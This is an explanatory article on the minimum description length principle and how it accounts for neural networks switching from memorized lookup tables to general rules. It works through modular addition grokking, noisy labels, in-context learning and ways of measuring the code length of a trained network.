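# Minimum description length and the switch from memorizing to rules in neural networks

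## What do memorizing, learning a rule and description length mean?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a way to choose between explanations of data by how well they compress it. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total number of bits, counting both the bits needed to describe the explanation and the further bits needed to describe the data using it. The principle is relevant to neural networks because a network can give correct answers on its training data either by storing them or by computing them, and these two solutions can have descriptions of very different lengths.

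Addition modulo 113 is a convenient example. It means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 110 and 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table of answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of the cells, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. For every pair, it outputs a probability for each of the 113 possible answers.

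One solution is a lookup table, in which the weights store the answer to each of the 3,830 training pairs. Such a network gets every training pair right, but it gets the other 9,000 or so right only by chance.

The other solution is a rule, which need not resemble school arithmetic. The rule that Nanda and colleagues describe places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. Full turns don't change the position on the circle, so the result is the sum modulo 113. To pick an answer, the rule scores every candidate c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks at 1 when c is the correct sum. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out, since the cosines for wrong candidates tend to cancel. The rule takes the same length to describe whether the training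 set holds a hundred cells or all 12,769, whereas a lookup table gets longer with every cell.

### Training loss as a code length

To compare the two solutions in bits, we need to turn predictions into message lengths. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses the standard picture of a sender and a receiver. Both have the list of inputs, which here are pairs of numbers. Only the sender has the labels, which here are the sums, and she has to transmit them without error.

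She needs a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. This limits how many codewords can be short. A codeword of k bits rules out every longer string that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^(−k) of all longer strings. No two codewords rule out the same string, so these fractions sum to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). A code with lengths k therefore corresponds to a distribution with probabilities 2^(−k), and any distribution corresponds to a code that uses log₂(1/p) bits, up to rounding, for an outcome of probability p. For example, four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average message is then 1.75 bits long, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords had equal length. No other code of this kind has a shorter average if the probabilities are correct.

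A network that outputs probabilities thus supplies a code for the labels. If sender and receiver both have the network, the labels y₁, …, yₙ for inputs x₁, …, xₙ cost

log₂(1/p(y₁ | x₁)) + … + log₂(1/p(yₙ | xₙ)) bits.

Rounding adds at most one bit to the whole sequence if the sender encodes it as one block. Blier and Ollivier point out that this sum is exactly the cross-entropy loss, which ordinary classifier training minimizes. Software usually reports the loss as an average per example and in nats, which use natural logarithms. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) converts nats to bits by dividing by ln 2, about 0.693.

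In the modular case, a network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of 4.73 nats, or 6.82 bits, per label. Encoding the 3,830 training labels then takes about 26,100 bits. If the network instead gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99, each label takes only 0.0145 bits, or about 56 bits in total. Confident mistakes add many bits, since a label takes 20 bits when the network gave the correct answer a one-in-a-million chance.

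### The two-part code

The figure of 56 bits leaves something out, because it assumes that the receiver already has the trained network. He cannot train it himself without the labels. If the network is a lookup table, everything the sender saved on the labels has gone into the weights, and she has to send those too. A two-part code includes both costs. For a model M and data D, the total is

L(M) + L(D | M),

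where L(M) is the number of bits that state the model and L(D | M) the number that state the data with the model's help. In its original form, the MDL principle selects the M that minimizes this sum.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct x-values, which leaves no errors to encode, but the sender has to state n coefficients. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The total description, coefficients plus errors, is usually shortest for a curve in between that fits the points well but not perfectly.

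The modular table is a clearer case, because a lookup table and a rule can both fit it perfectly. If the model has learned nothing, the first part of the message, which describes the model, takes almost no bits, but the second part takes 6.82 bits per label. A lookup table reduces the second part to zero, but the first part must then list the answers, at 6.82 bits each unless they have some pattern that can shorten the list. The table therefore saves nothing, because it only moves the same 26,100 bits from the second part to the first. A rule also reduces the second part to zero, and its first part has a fixed length. The rule gives the shorter message once the amount of data passes the crossover, where the two solutions have equal totals.

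The fixed length of the model's description depends on the code for models, and the principle has a weaker basis for choosing that code. Grünwald argues that once a model assigns probabilities, there is only one reasonable code for the data. Nothing comparable settles the code for models, and the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Neural networks also have real-number weights, which have a finite code only after rounding to a chosen precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision itself affects the trade-off. Prequential codes, which encode each item with a model trained only on the items before it, avoid this problem because the sender never transmits the weights.

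Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, set out the modern form of the principle, which deals with the arbitrariness in another way. Instead of coding one model at a time, it gives a whole family of models a single distribution over possible data sets. The most basic choice is the normalized maximum likelihood distribution. For each possible data set, take the probability that the best-fitting member of the family assigns to it, then divide by the sum of these best fits over all possible data sets. The code length of the actual data is then

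log₂(1/best fit) + log₂(sum of best fits over all possible data sets).

The second term is the complexity of the family, which measures how many different data sets the family could have fitted. For the family of all lookup tables on the 3,830 training pairs, there are 113^3830 possible labelings, and for each one some table gives it probability 1. These probabilities sum to 113^3830, whose logarithm is 26,100 bits, the same number needed to send the labels outright. A family that contains one fixed rule has a complexity of zero, and the only remaining bits are those that identify which family the sender is using. In this version, memorization takes as many bits as before, but nobody has to invent a code for tables. Grünwald and Roos show that the two-part code is a special case of a more general version of this construction.

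### Kolmogorov complexity

The models could also be arbitrary computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

Grünwald's example contrasts two strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the string itself. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance of shortening a random string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Labels without any pattern are like the coin tosses, so no rule for them can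 be more than trivially shorter than a table.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then run it on every string, shortest first, until it found one with a complexity of at least a billion bits, and print that string. The second program consists of the first plus a short loop and the number one billion. If it is less than a billion bits long, it describes the string in fewer bits than the shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, raising the threshold far enough produces the same contradiction, because writing down a larger number takes only a few more bits.

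Upper bounds, however, are easy to get. A string compressed by any method, together with the decompressor, forms a program that prints the string, so the string's true complexity cannot exceed the length of that program. But a compressor's failure to shorten a string does not prove that the string lacks structure. Ordinary file compression finds no pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program can generate as many of them as one likes.

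Complexity also depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. If a program in language B prints a string, then the same program together with an interpreter for B, written in language A, prints it too. Hence

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every string x. The same argument holds with A and B exchanged. For long enough data the constant ceases to matter, but Grünwald warns that the theorem has little to offer on small samples. The modular training set is a small sample in this sense, since an interpreter can easily take more than 26,100 bits. One could even design a language with a one-letter command that prints those 3,830 answers, and in that language memorizing would be the shortest description.

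For neural networks, the architecture and the code for the weights serve as the description language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) works this out for two-part codes. A prior over the weights determines how many bits each setting takes, and so which solutions count as simple. Even codes whose model class can express any computation have minimum lengths that agree only up to an additive constant, so a claim that one network is simpler than another is incomplete unless the code is specified.

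### Code length as a prior probability

Choosing the shortest two-part code is the same calculation as choosing the most probable model in Bayesian statistics. Since L(D | M) = −log₂ P(D | M),

L(M) + L(D | M) = −log₂ 2^(−L(M)) − log₂ P(D | M)

= −log₂ [2^(−L(M)) × P(D | M)].

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of M is proportional to its prior probability times P(D | M). If each model's prior is proportional to 2^(−L(M)), the model with the shortest total code also has the highest posterior. These priors add up to no more than 1, by the Kraft inequality. Each extra bit of length halves the prior, so if two models fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one is 1,024 times as probable.

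Grünwald describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data that makes no claim about what is likely to be true. Critics have attacked it as a claim that the world is simple, and he quotes Geoff Webb's question: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" On a small sample, the best-fitting member of a very rich family may predict badly even when the family contains the truth. Grünwald and Roos draw the same distinction between a learning strategy and a claim about truth with what they call a luckiness function, which replaces the prior. It gives a high value to models that one hopes will already predict well on little data, including models that one expects to abandon later. The algebra also doesn't show how networks learn. The claim that training tends to find models with a high value of 2^(−L(M)) would be empirical and need its own evidence.

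### Grokking, weight decay and in-context learning

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported and named it. They trained small transformers on partly filled tables of operations such as modular division, using symbols with no internal structure, and compared the task to solving a Sudoku. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models other than neural networks, including linear regression. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in the mod 113 network as one "from rote memorization to principled understanding". However, the definition of grokking covers only the training and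 test accuracy curves, not whether the network has replaced a memorized table with a rule.

Weight decay is a training penalty that shrinks every weight in a network by a small fraction at each step, while the optimizer also adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay parameter of 1, which makes that fraction 0.1%, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 steps. The simplest form of weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Under the code that matches this prior, small weights take fewer bits to state than large ones.

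In in-context learning, a network adapts its predictions to examples in its input without changing its weights. Suppose each input sequence lists pairs (x, y) from a hidden linear function whose coefficients differ between sequences, and the network has to predict the last y. A lookup table would hold the coefficients of every function in the training data, and the network would check which of them matched the pairs in the input. A rule would be a procedure such as least squares, which estimates the coefficients from the pairs and so also works for functions that were not in the training data.

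## When is a rule cheaper to describe than a lookup table?

Whether a rule or a lookup table has the shorter description depends on whether new training examples add new facts. If every example brings a new fact, the table grows with the data and the rule eventually becomes shorter. If new examples keep drawing on the same few facts, the table stops growing, and its total description length can end up below the rule's because it predicts slightly better. The calculations for both cases are illustrations that use assumed rather than measured values for inputs such as the length of a rule.

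### Separate facts

In the modular addition task, sending n answers takes 6.82n bits. A lookup table that stores them takes the same number of bits, so the table compresses nothing. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about lookup tables in general.

Blier and Ollivier compared random and true labels on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits whose labels take 199,000 bits to send uncompressed. They trained a network to minimize the combined length of its weights and the labels. With random labels, the total settled at the uncompressed length, and the weights held no information. The same network can memorize random labels under ordinary training, but doing so would not have shortened the total. With the true labels, the total fell below the uncompressed length, and about half of it was information in the weights.

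A rule takes a fixed C bits and then supplies every answer. It is shorter than the table when

C < 6.82n, or n > C/6.82.

If C is 200 bits, the rule becomes shorter than the table at 30 examples. If C is 10,000 bits, it takes 1,467 examples. With fewer examples, the table is the better choice by the MDL criterion. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calls memorization the rational solution when there is too little data to justify describing any structured model.

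Both values of C are plausible for the same rule. In a programming language with a remainder operator, (a + b) % 113 fits easily into 25 characters, which is 200 bits at 8 bits per character. A network has no remainder operator, and its input symbols have no inherent order. To use the circular rule, it needs two coordinates to place each of the 113 numbers on each circle. Five circles require 1,130 coordinates, or 10,170 bits at 9 bits each, not counting the weights that combine the angles and score the candidates.

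C can also be much smaller than 200 bits if the receiver already has programs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Naming one of the four takes 2 bits, less than encoding a single answer. Donoway and colleagues analyse a learner that only has to choose among m known rules. One example can settle the choice if only one of the rules fits it, and they suggest this is why a little extra training can bring out an ability that a pretrained network already has. Marty and colleagues likewise argue that pretraining shortens the description of complex solutions, so less data is needed to justify them.

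The table's length also depends on the description language. The figure of 6.82 bits per answer is for an efficient code, and a network's weights may store answers less efficiently. At 10 bits per answer, the network's table would be as long as the 10,000-bit rule at 1,000 examples, although sending the raw labels would still be shortest below 1,467 examples.

C also has an upper limit. The whole addition table has 12,769 cells and takes about 87,100 bits, so a rule longer than that is never worth stating for this task. A trained network written out naively is far above the limit. The one-layer transformer that DeMoss and colleagues used for addition has 196,608 weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices alone. At the standard 32 bits per weight, these take 6.3 million bits, about 72 times as much as the table. The network's description can be shorter than the table only if the code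 for the weights exploits their regularities.

The labels in actual training sets take up little space. DeMoss and colleagues trained on 20% of the cells for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. The 20% sets each have 2,554 labels, which take up about 2.2 kB, roughly a page of plain text. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained on half of the cells. The last column of the table below shows what a rule would save if C were 10,000 bits.

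| Training set (modulus 113) | Labels | Raw label cost | Saving from a 10,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues, addition and multiplication (20%) | 2,554 | 17,400 bits (2.2 kB) | 7,400 bits |
| DeMoss and colleagues, subtraction and division (30%) | 3,831 | 26,100 bits (3.3 kB) | 16,100 bits |
| Liu and Lu (50%) | 6,384 | 43,500 bits (5.4 kB) | 33,500 bits |
| All cells | 12,769 | 87,100 bits (10.9 kB) | 77,100 bits |

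All of these sets are past the crossover at 1,467, but not by a large margin. A rule of 20,000 bits would be longer than the labels in the first row and shorter than those in the second. To predict where a real network will switch, we therefore first have to measure how many bits the rule takes in that network.

### Wrong labels

Real data contain errors, which no rule predicts. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, each replaced at random by one of the other 112 answers, which is the kind of noise that Liu and Lu use. The sender can still state the rule, but she has to add a list of exceptions. Marking which labels are wrong takes

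0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits per label.

Correcting a wrong label takes log₂ 112 = 6.81 bits, and since one label in ten needs correcting, this adds 0.68 bits per label. The total with the rule is C + 1.15n bits. The table still takes 6.82n bits, because a wrong label takes as many bits as a right one. The rule now saves 5.67 bits per example instead of 6.82, so the crossover moves from 1,467 to 1,764 examples for a 10,000-bit rule and from 30 to 36 for a 200-bit rule.

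The average is also 1.15 bits per label without a list of exceptions, if the network gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other answers. A correct label then takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one 10.1 bits. With an ideal code, the total length is therefore the same whether the network memorizes the exceptions or leaves them as errors in the second part of the message. In a real network, leaving them as errors takes 11.5 bits per exception overall (1.15 divided by 0.1), so memorizing them shortens the total only if the weights store each one in fewer bits.

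Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on half of a modular addition table with 35% of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks learned the rule and also memorized the wrong labels, so both training and test accuracy came close to 100%. With enough weight decay, test accuracy was still 100%, but training accuracy levelled off near 65% because the networks gave the correct sums for the corrupted pairs. With intermediate weight decay, they memorized some of the wrong labels and corrected the rest. During regularized training, the networks first grokked with the wrong labels still memorized, then dropped them. This is what one would expect if weight decay penalizes storing the exceptions more than the training loss penalizes getting them wrong, although Doshi and colleagues measured accuracies and the structure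 of the weights, not description length in bits.

They also located the exceptions. Neurons with periodic weights implemented the rule, and removing the least periodic neurons reduced accuracy on the wrong labels while test accuracy stayed high. In networks with a different activation function, Liu and Lu found that sorting whole neurons into two groups only partly separated the rule from the exceptions. Splitting each neuron's weights by frequency worked much better. A network that computes a rule plus exceptions therefore need not keep the two apart in its weights.

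Liu and Lu's most extreme case, with 80% wrong labels, is a harder test for the code-length account. By the same formula, the rule and its exceptions take 6.17 bits per label, so the rule saves only 0.65 bits per label, or about 4,200 bits over 6,384 training labels. If the rule took 10,000 bits, a plain table would be the shortest description, even if the training set included all 12,769 cells. Yet they recovered near-perfect test accuracy from such networks by keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron. Either the rule takes fewer than 4,200 bits in these networks, or training produced a rule that the shortest code would have left out, and their results don't show which.

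### Partial rules

A network can also combine part of a rule with part of a table. Because addition gives the same result in either order, a table can use one entry for both 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Suppose that stating this swap rule takes 50 bits. In a random training set of 435 pairs, only about seven also appear in reverse order, which is just enough to save 50 bits. In a set of 1,467, about 83 do, which saves 570 bits. The plain table is therefore the shortest description up to about 435 examples, followed by the table with the swap rule. The full 10,000-bit rule becomes the shortest at around 1,550 examples. Without the swap rule, this would happen somewhat earlier.

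Some architectures have the swap rule built in. Liu and Lu note that if a network processes both inputs with the same first-layer weights, it gives the same output for a + b and b + a. It therefore cannot memorize random wrong labels that differ between the two orders, however many neurons it has.

With enough intermediate solutions of this kind, the switch from table to rule can be gradual. Marty and colleagues compared trained networks with an idealized learner that always selects the shortest code from a set of separate solutions. That learner jumps from one solution to the next, but the networks changed gradually around the predicted crossover. The researchers suggest that this may be due to hybrid solutions, which use part of the complex pattern and still draw on the simpler one.

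### Tasks that repeat

So far, each new training pair has added an answer that the table lacked. Repeating the same pairs doesn't change how the table compares with the rule. Ordinary training goes through the examples thousands of times, but the sender transmits each label only once. Even if the training set contained duplicates, both the table and the rule would predict them perfectly, so neither would gain an advantage.

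The comparison changes when the table predicts better than the rule. Leaving a wrong label as an error takes about 10 bits. If the same wrong label appeared ten times, the errors would take about 100 bits, and memorizing it once would take far fewer. In-context learning is a more important example. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of input–output pairs from linear functions. They drew the coefficients of D functions once, before training, where D is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one of these functions, chosen at random, with fresh inputs and noise.

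Two predictors are natural for such data. The memorizing predictor assumes that the function is one of the D training functions and weights each by how well it fits the pairs seen so far. The generalizing predictor assumes only that the coefficients come from the distribution behind the training functions, and it estimates them from the pairs. On training data, the memorizing predictor has an advantage because it only has to identify the right function, which takes just 6 bits when there are 64 functions, whereas the generalizing predictor has to estimate every coefficient. The advantage is largest early in a sequence and shrinks as more pairs make the estimates accurate.

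Let K_M and K_G be the numbers of bits that state the memorizing and generalizing predictors. After N sequences, the two totals are

K_M + N × (loss per sequence of the memorizing predictor)

and

K_G + N × (loss per sequence of the generalizing predictor).

They are equal at

N* = (K_M − K_G) / (loss saved per sequence).

The table contains the D functions and nothing about individual sequences, so K_M doesn't grow with N. Beyond N*, the table has the shorter total description length.

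For example, a table of 64 functions with 8 coefficients each, stored at 16 bits per coefficient, takes 64 × 8 × 16 = 8,192 bits. If the table saves 0.01 bits per sequence over the rule and K_G is negligible, the crossover comes at 8,192/0.01 = 819,200 sequences. The rule is shorter below this number and the table above it, which is the reverse of the order in modular addition. A saving of 0.1 bits per sequence would lower the crossover to 81,920.

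New facts lengthen a table, but repeated use offsets the added length if the table predicts better than the rule. A training set can add new facts and repeat old ones at the same time. In the illustration, the two totals are equal at 819,200 sequences. One more function would add 128 bits to the table and make the rule's total the shorter one again, unless the saving per sequence also rose. More sequences from the original 64 functions would make the table's total shorter than the rule's.

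Adding functions is likely to reduce the saving, because a large random sample of functions resembles the full distribution, so the two predictors give nearly the same answers. If going from 64 to 128 functions doubled the table and halved the saving, N* would quadruple to about 3.3 million. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the training time transformers take to switch to memorizing also grows faster than in proportion to the number of functions.

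With very few functions, the rule may never be the shorter description. If K_G is 2,000 bits rather than negligible, a table of 15 functions, at 1,920 bits, is shorter than the rule and also predicts better from the first sequence. With 64 functions and the original saving, the higher K_G only lowers the crossover from 819,200 to 619,200 sequences.

The same formula applies outside in-context learning. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured images of digits to predict whether the digit was at least 5, with some of the labels flipped at random. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, images labelled "at least 5" were red and the rest were green. In the other, the colours were reversed. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of K random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 2K patterns could identify the environment and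 read the label from the colour, even when the label had been flipped.

With 15% of the labels flipped, a rule based on the digit's shape leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, and the memorized patterns leave none. For K = 50, listing 100 patterns of 32 pixels, each with one extra bit for the environment, takes 3,300 bits. If the table took 3,300 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it would give the shorter total after about 5,400 images. A larger K lengthens the table without further reducing the bits needed per label, and Marty and colleagues found that it also delayed the switch in trained networks.

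They also describe a crossover at smaller amounts of data. When one environment is more common than the other, colour alone predicts the label fairly well, and it is simpler to describe than the digit's shape. With very little data, the shortest code therefore uses colour. With more data, it uses shape, which predicts better. If memorized patterns predict better still, the shortest code uses those once there is enough data. In that case, the shape rule, which carries over to new environments, gives the shortest code only for intermediate amounts of data.

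## How can the code length of a trained network be measured?

The crossovers calculated so far use assumed lengths for the rule. Measuring its length in a real network requires a code for the weights. The most obvious code is the file that stores the network, but it is far too long because most of its digits are left over from the random start and random course of training. Researchers have developed several codes that leave these digits out, but different codes sometimes rank the same two networks differently by simplicity.

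### Why stored weights make a poor code

The one-layer transformer that DeMoss and colleagues trained on modular addition takes 6.3 million bits to store at 32 bits per weight. An untrained copy takes just as many, even though its weights are pseudorandom numbers that a few lines of code and a random seed would regenerate exactly. Zipping the file of untrained weights barely shortens it, because ordinary compressors don't detect that a short program generated the numbers.

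Training changes the weights, but many of their digits remain arbitrary. A 32-bit weight has about seven significant decimal digits. If changes beyond the third digit don't noticeably affect the predictions, the last four reflect only the initialization and the random order of the training examples. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that storing the weights directly can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for a large model trained on little data. The number of parameters has a similar weakness. In *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023) consider it poorly justified as a measure of complexity when a model has more parameters than training examples.

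Blier and Ollivier compared the code length of image classifiers with that of the labels they predict. The MNIST labels take 199,000 bits uncompressed, but a network that predicts them takes at least 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour images in ten classes, the labels take 166,000 bits and the network 428 million. Published methods that prune and round the weights reduced the networks to about 400,000 bits for MNIST and 14 million for CIFAR-10, still more than the labels take.

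A different experiment produced a much shorter code. Researchers trained an MNIST network by adjusting only 290 numbers, which set its position within a random slice of weight space. The sender and receiver can both generate the slice from a seed, so the sender only has to transmit the 290 numbers, which take 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. The network classified 90% of the test digits correctly. This length leaves out the bits needed to correct the network's errors, but it shows that a working network can be described in far fewer bits than its stored weights take up.

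### Weights at limited precision

In the code that matches weight decay, the sender rounds every weight to the same fine grid and encodes it with a bell-shaped prior. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, called this uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits" because some weights can be very imprecise without affecting the predictions much.

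One method replaces each weight with a bell-shaped distribution and lets training adjust both its mean and its spread. The network makes its predictions using values drawn at random from these distributions. More noise in a weight makes it shorter to describe but adds errors to the predictions, which lengthens the part of the message that encodes those errors. Training therefore leaves a lot of noise only in weights whose exact values matter little.

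A noisy weight takes no more bits to send than an exact one, even though it has a spread as well as a mean. The "bits-back" argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004) trace to Wallace in 1990 in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, shows why. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw an exact value from each weight's distribution. She sends these values, encoded with a prior that the receiver also knows, and then the labels, encoded with the resulting network. The receiver now has all the training data, so he can run the same learning algorithm and get the same distributions. From these and the exact values, he can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so we subtract their number from the total.

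Take a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/16, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a grid with spacing 2^(−20), the exact value takes 22.05 bits on average, and the receiver recovers 18.05 random bits. The net length is 4.00 bits. A grid with spacing 2^(−30) would add ten bits to both numbers, so the choice of grid no longer matters. In general, a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s takes

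log₂(σ/s) + (s² + μ² − σ²)/(2σ² ln 2) bits,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prior. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the weight's distribution and the prior, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If the network works equally well with any value the prior is likely to produce, the weight can keep the prior's own distribution and takes no bits at all.

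The best amount of noise depends on the amount of data. Halving the noise level s adds about one bit to the code for the weight. If small errors in the weight add a·s² bits to the code for the labels, the total code length is shortest when a·s² is about 0.72 bits. With four times as many examples, a is four times as large, so the best s is half as large and the weight takes one more bit. Each weight that matters therefore takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n examples, plus a constant.

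Hinton and van Camp let training adjust the prior along with the weights, and ignored the few bits needed to send the prior's parameters. They also proposed using a mixture of several bell curves as the prior, which gives short codes to weights that cluster around, say, 0 and 1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses adaptive priors of this kind to make its theoretical codes for transformers more flexible.

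Researchers now call this a variational code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures a small classifier's complexity by the total KL divergence of its weights. Blier and Ollivier also used a variational code when they compared true and random labels.

### The prequential code

With a prequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. She and the receiver agree on an architecture, a training algorithm and a random seed. She encodes the first label with the untrained network, and both of them train on it. She encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. Their networks stay identical because both have trained on the same labels in the same way. The total length is

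log₂(1/p₁(y₁ | x₁)) + log₂(1/p₂(y₂ | x₂)) + … + log₂(1/pₙ(yₙ | xₙ)),

where pᵢ is the network after training on the first i − 1 examples. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network himself.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice the sender encodes the labels in blocks. The table shows how this might work for the 3,830 training pairs of the modular addition task, using invented loss values.

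| Pairs in the block | Pairs already used for training | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | none | 6.82 | 6,820 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 3,000 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 3,001–3,830 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 17 |

The whole message takes 10,337 bits instead of 26,100. A network that only memorizes would not shorten the message, because each new block consists of pairs it has not yet seen. Their labels would still take at least 6.82 bits each on average, and more if the network made confident mistakes. A prequential code is therefore short only if the network generalizes early. The code length also depends on how long each round of training lasts. If training stops many steps before the network would grok, the measured length is that of a memorizing network.

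Subtracting the bits that the labels would take if the receiver already had the final network from the total code length gives an estimate of the length of the network alone. If the final network needs 0.01 bits per label, or 38 bits for all the labels, the network accounts for about 10,300 bits. Marty and colleagues describe this quantity as the area between the curve of the loss on new examples and the curve's final level.

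Finzi and colleagues describe this subtraction as heuristic. Each of the two lengths is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so their difference isn't necessarily an upper bound on anything. The theorem behind the subtraction guarantees that a program of about this length exists, but not that it would run in a reasonable time.

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier found that prequential codes were much shorter than variational ones. The MNIST labels took 4,100 bits with the best prequential code and 22,000 to 24,000 with the best variational code. For CIFAR-10, the lengths were 45,300 and 89,000 bits. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also less accurate. On CIFAR-10, they classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for the best prequential network.

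This was surprising because variational training directly minimizes the variational code length, whereas the prequential results came from ordinary training. Blier and Ollivier tried several priors and doubted that the prior was the cause. Other possible causes were imperfect optimization and the assumption that the noise in each weight is independent. Even an ideal Bayesian code might have been longer than the prequential one. They did not settle the cause, but they showed that a network with millions of weights can compress its training labels even when the code includes everything the network has learned.

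One weakness of prequential codes is that large networks often predict badly after training on only a few examples, and those early losses stay in the total. One of the CIFAR-10 networks predicted better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total code length so far did not fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this delay by letting the sender switch between models, including copies of the same network that had stopped training at different times.

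### The singular two-part code

If each of d weights takes ½ log₂ n bits, the whole model takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. This holds for regular models, in which every change to the weights changes the predictions. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to the weights leave the predictions the same. For example, if an output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output, so specifying both separately wastes bits.

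*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-part code for singular models. The code's length depends on how much of the weight space gives nearly the same predictions. If that region fills a fraction V of the space, its code takes log₂(1/V) bits, so a region that fills 1/256 of the space takes 8 bits. Larger regions get shorter codes because the weights can be described less precisely.

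When the tolerance ε (the largest acceptable increase in loss) is small, the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Stating the weights then takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, plus terms that grow more slowly as ε shrinks. Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with three loss functions, each with two weights.

In the regular case, the loss rises in every direction, as w₁² + w₂² does. The acceptable weights form a disc or an ellipse whose width is proportional to √ε in both directions, so its area is proportional to ε, and λ = 1. At a tolerance of 2^(−8), stating the weights takes about 8 bits.

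If the loss depends only on w₁, as in w₁², the acceptable weights form a strip along the w₂ axis. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length is fixed, so λ = 1/2, and the same tolerance requires about 4 bits.

The third loss has a more complicated flat region and λ = 1/4. One example is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. The low-loss area around them shrinks only as the fourth root of ε, so stating the weights takes about 2 bits, although the model still has two parameters.

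A two-part code also has to choose the tolerance. A small one lengthens the description of the weights, while a large one adds to the length of the data. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, since n examples can't reliably distinguish models that differ by much less. Substituting this for ε gives the theorem. There is a two-part code whose excess length, compared with a code that uses the true distribution of the data, is

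λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that also comes from the geometry. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the older (d/2) log n. With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. A regular model with 1,000 weights would have an excess of about 10,000 bits, while a singular one with λ = 50 would have about 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that some setting of the weights reproduces this distribution exactly. It also requires a smooth enough loss and a minimum probability for every outcome. The words of a text are not independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for applications to language. They suggest treating each full context window, the stretch of text the model reads at once, as one example. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it does not determine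 how large the remaining term is for a particular training set.

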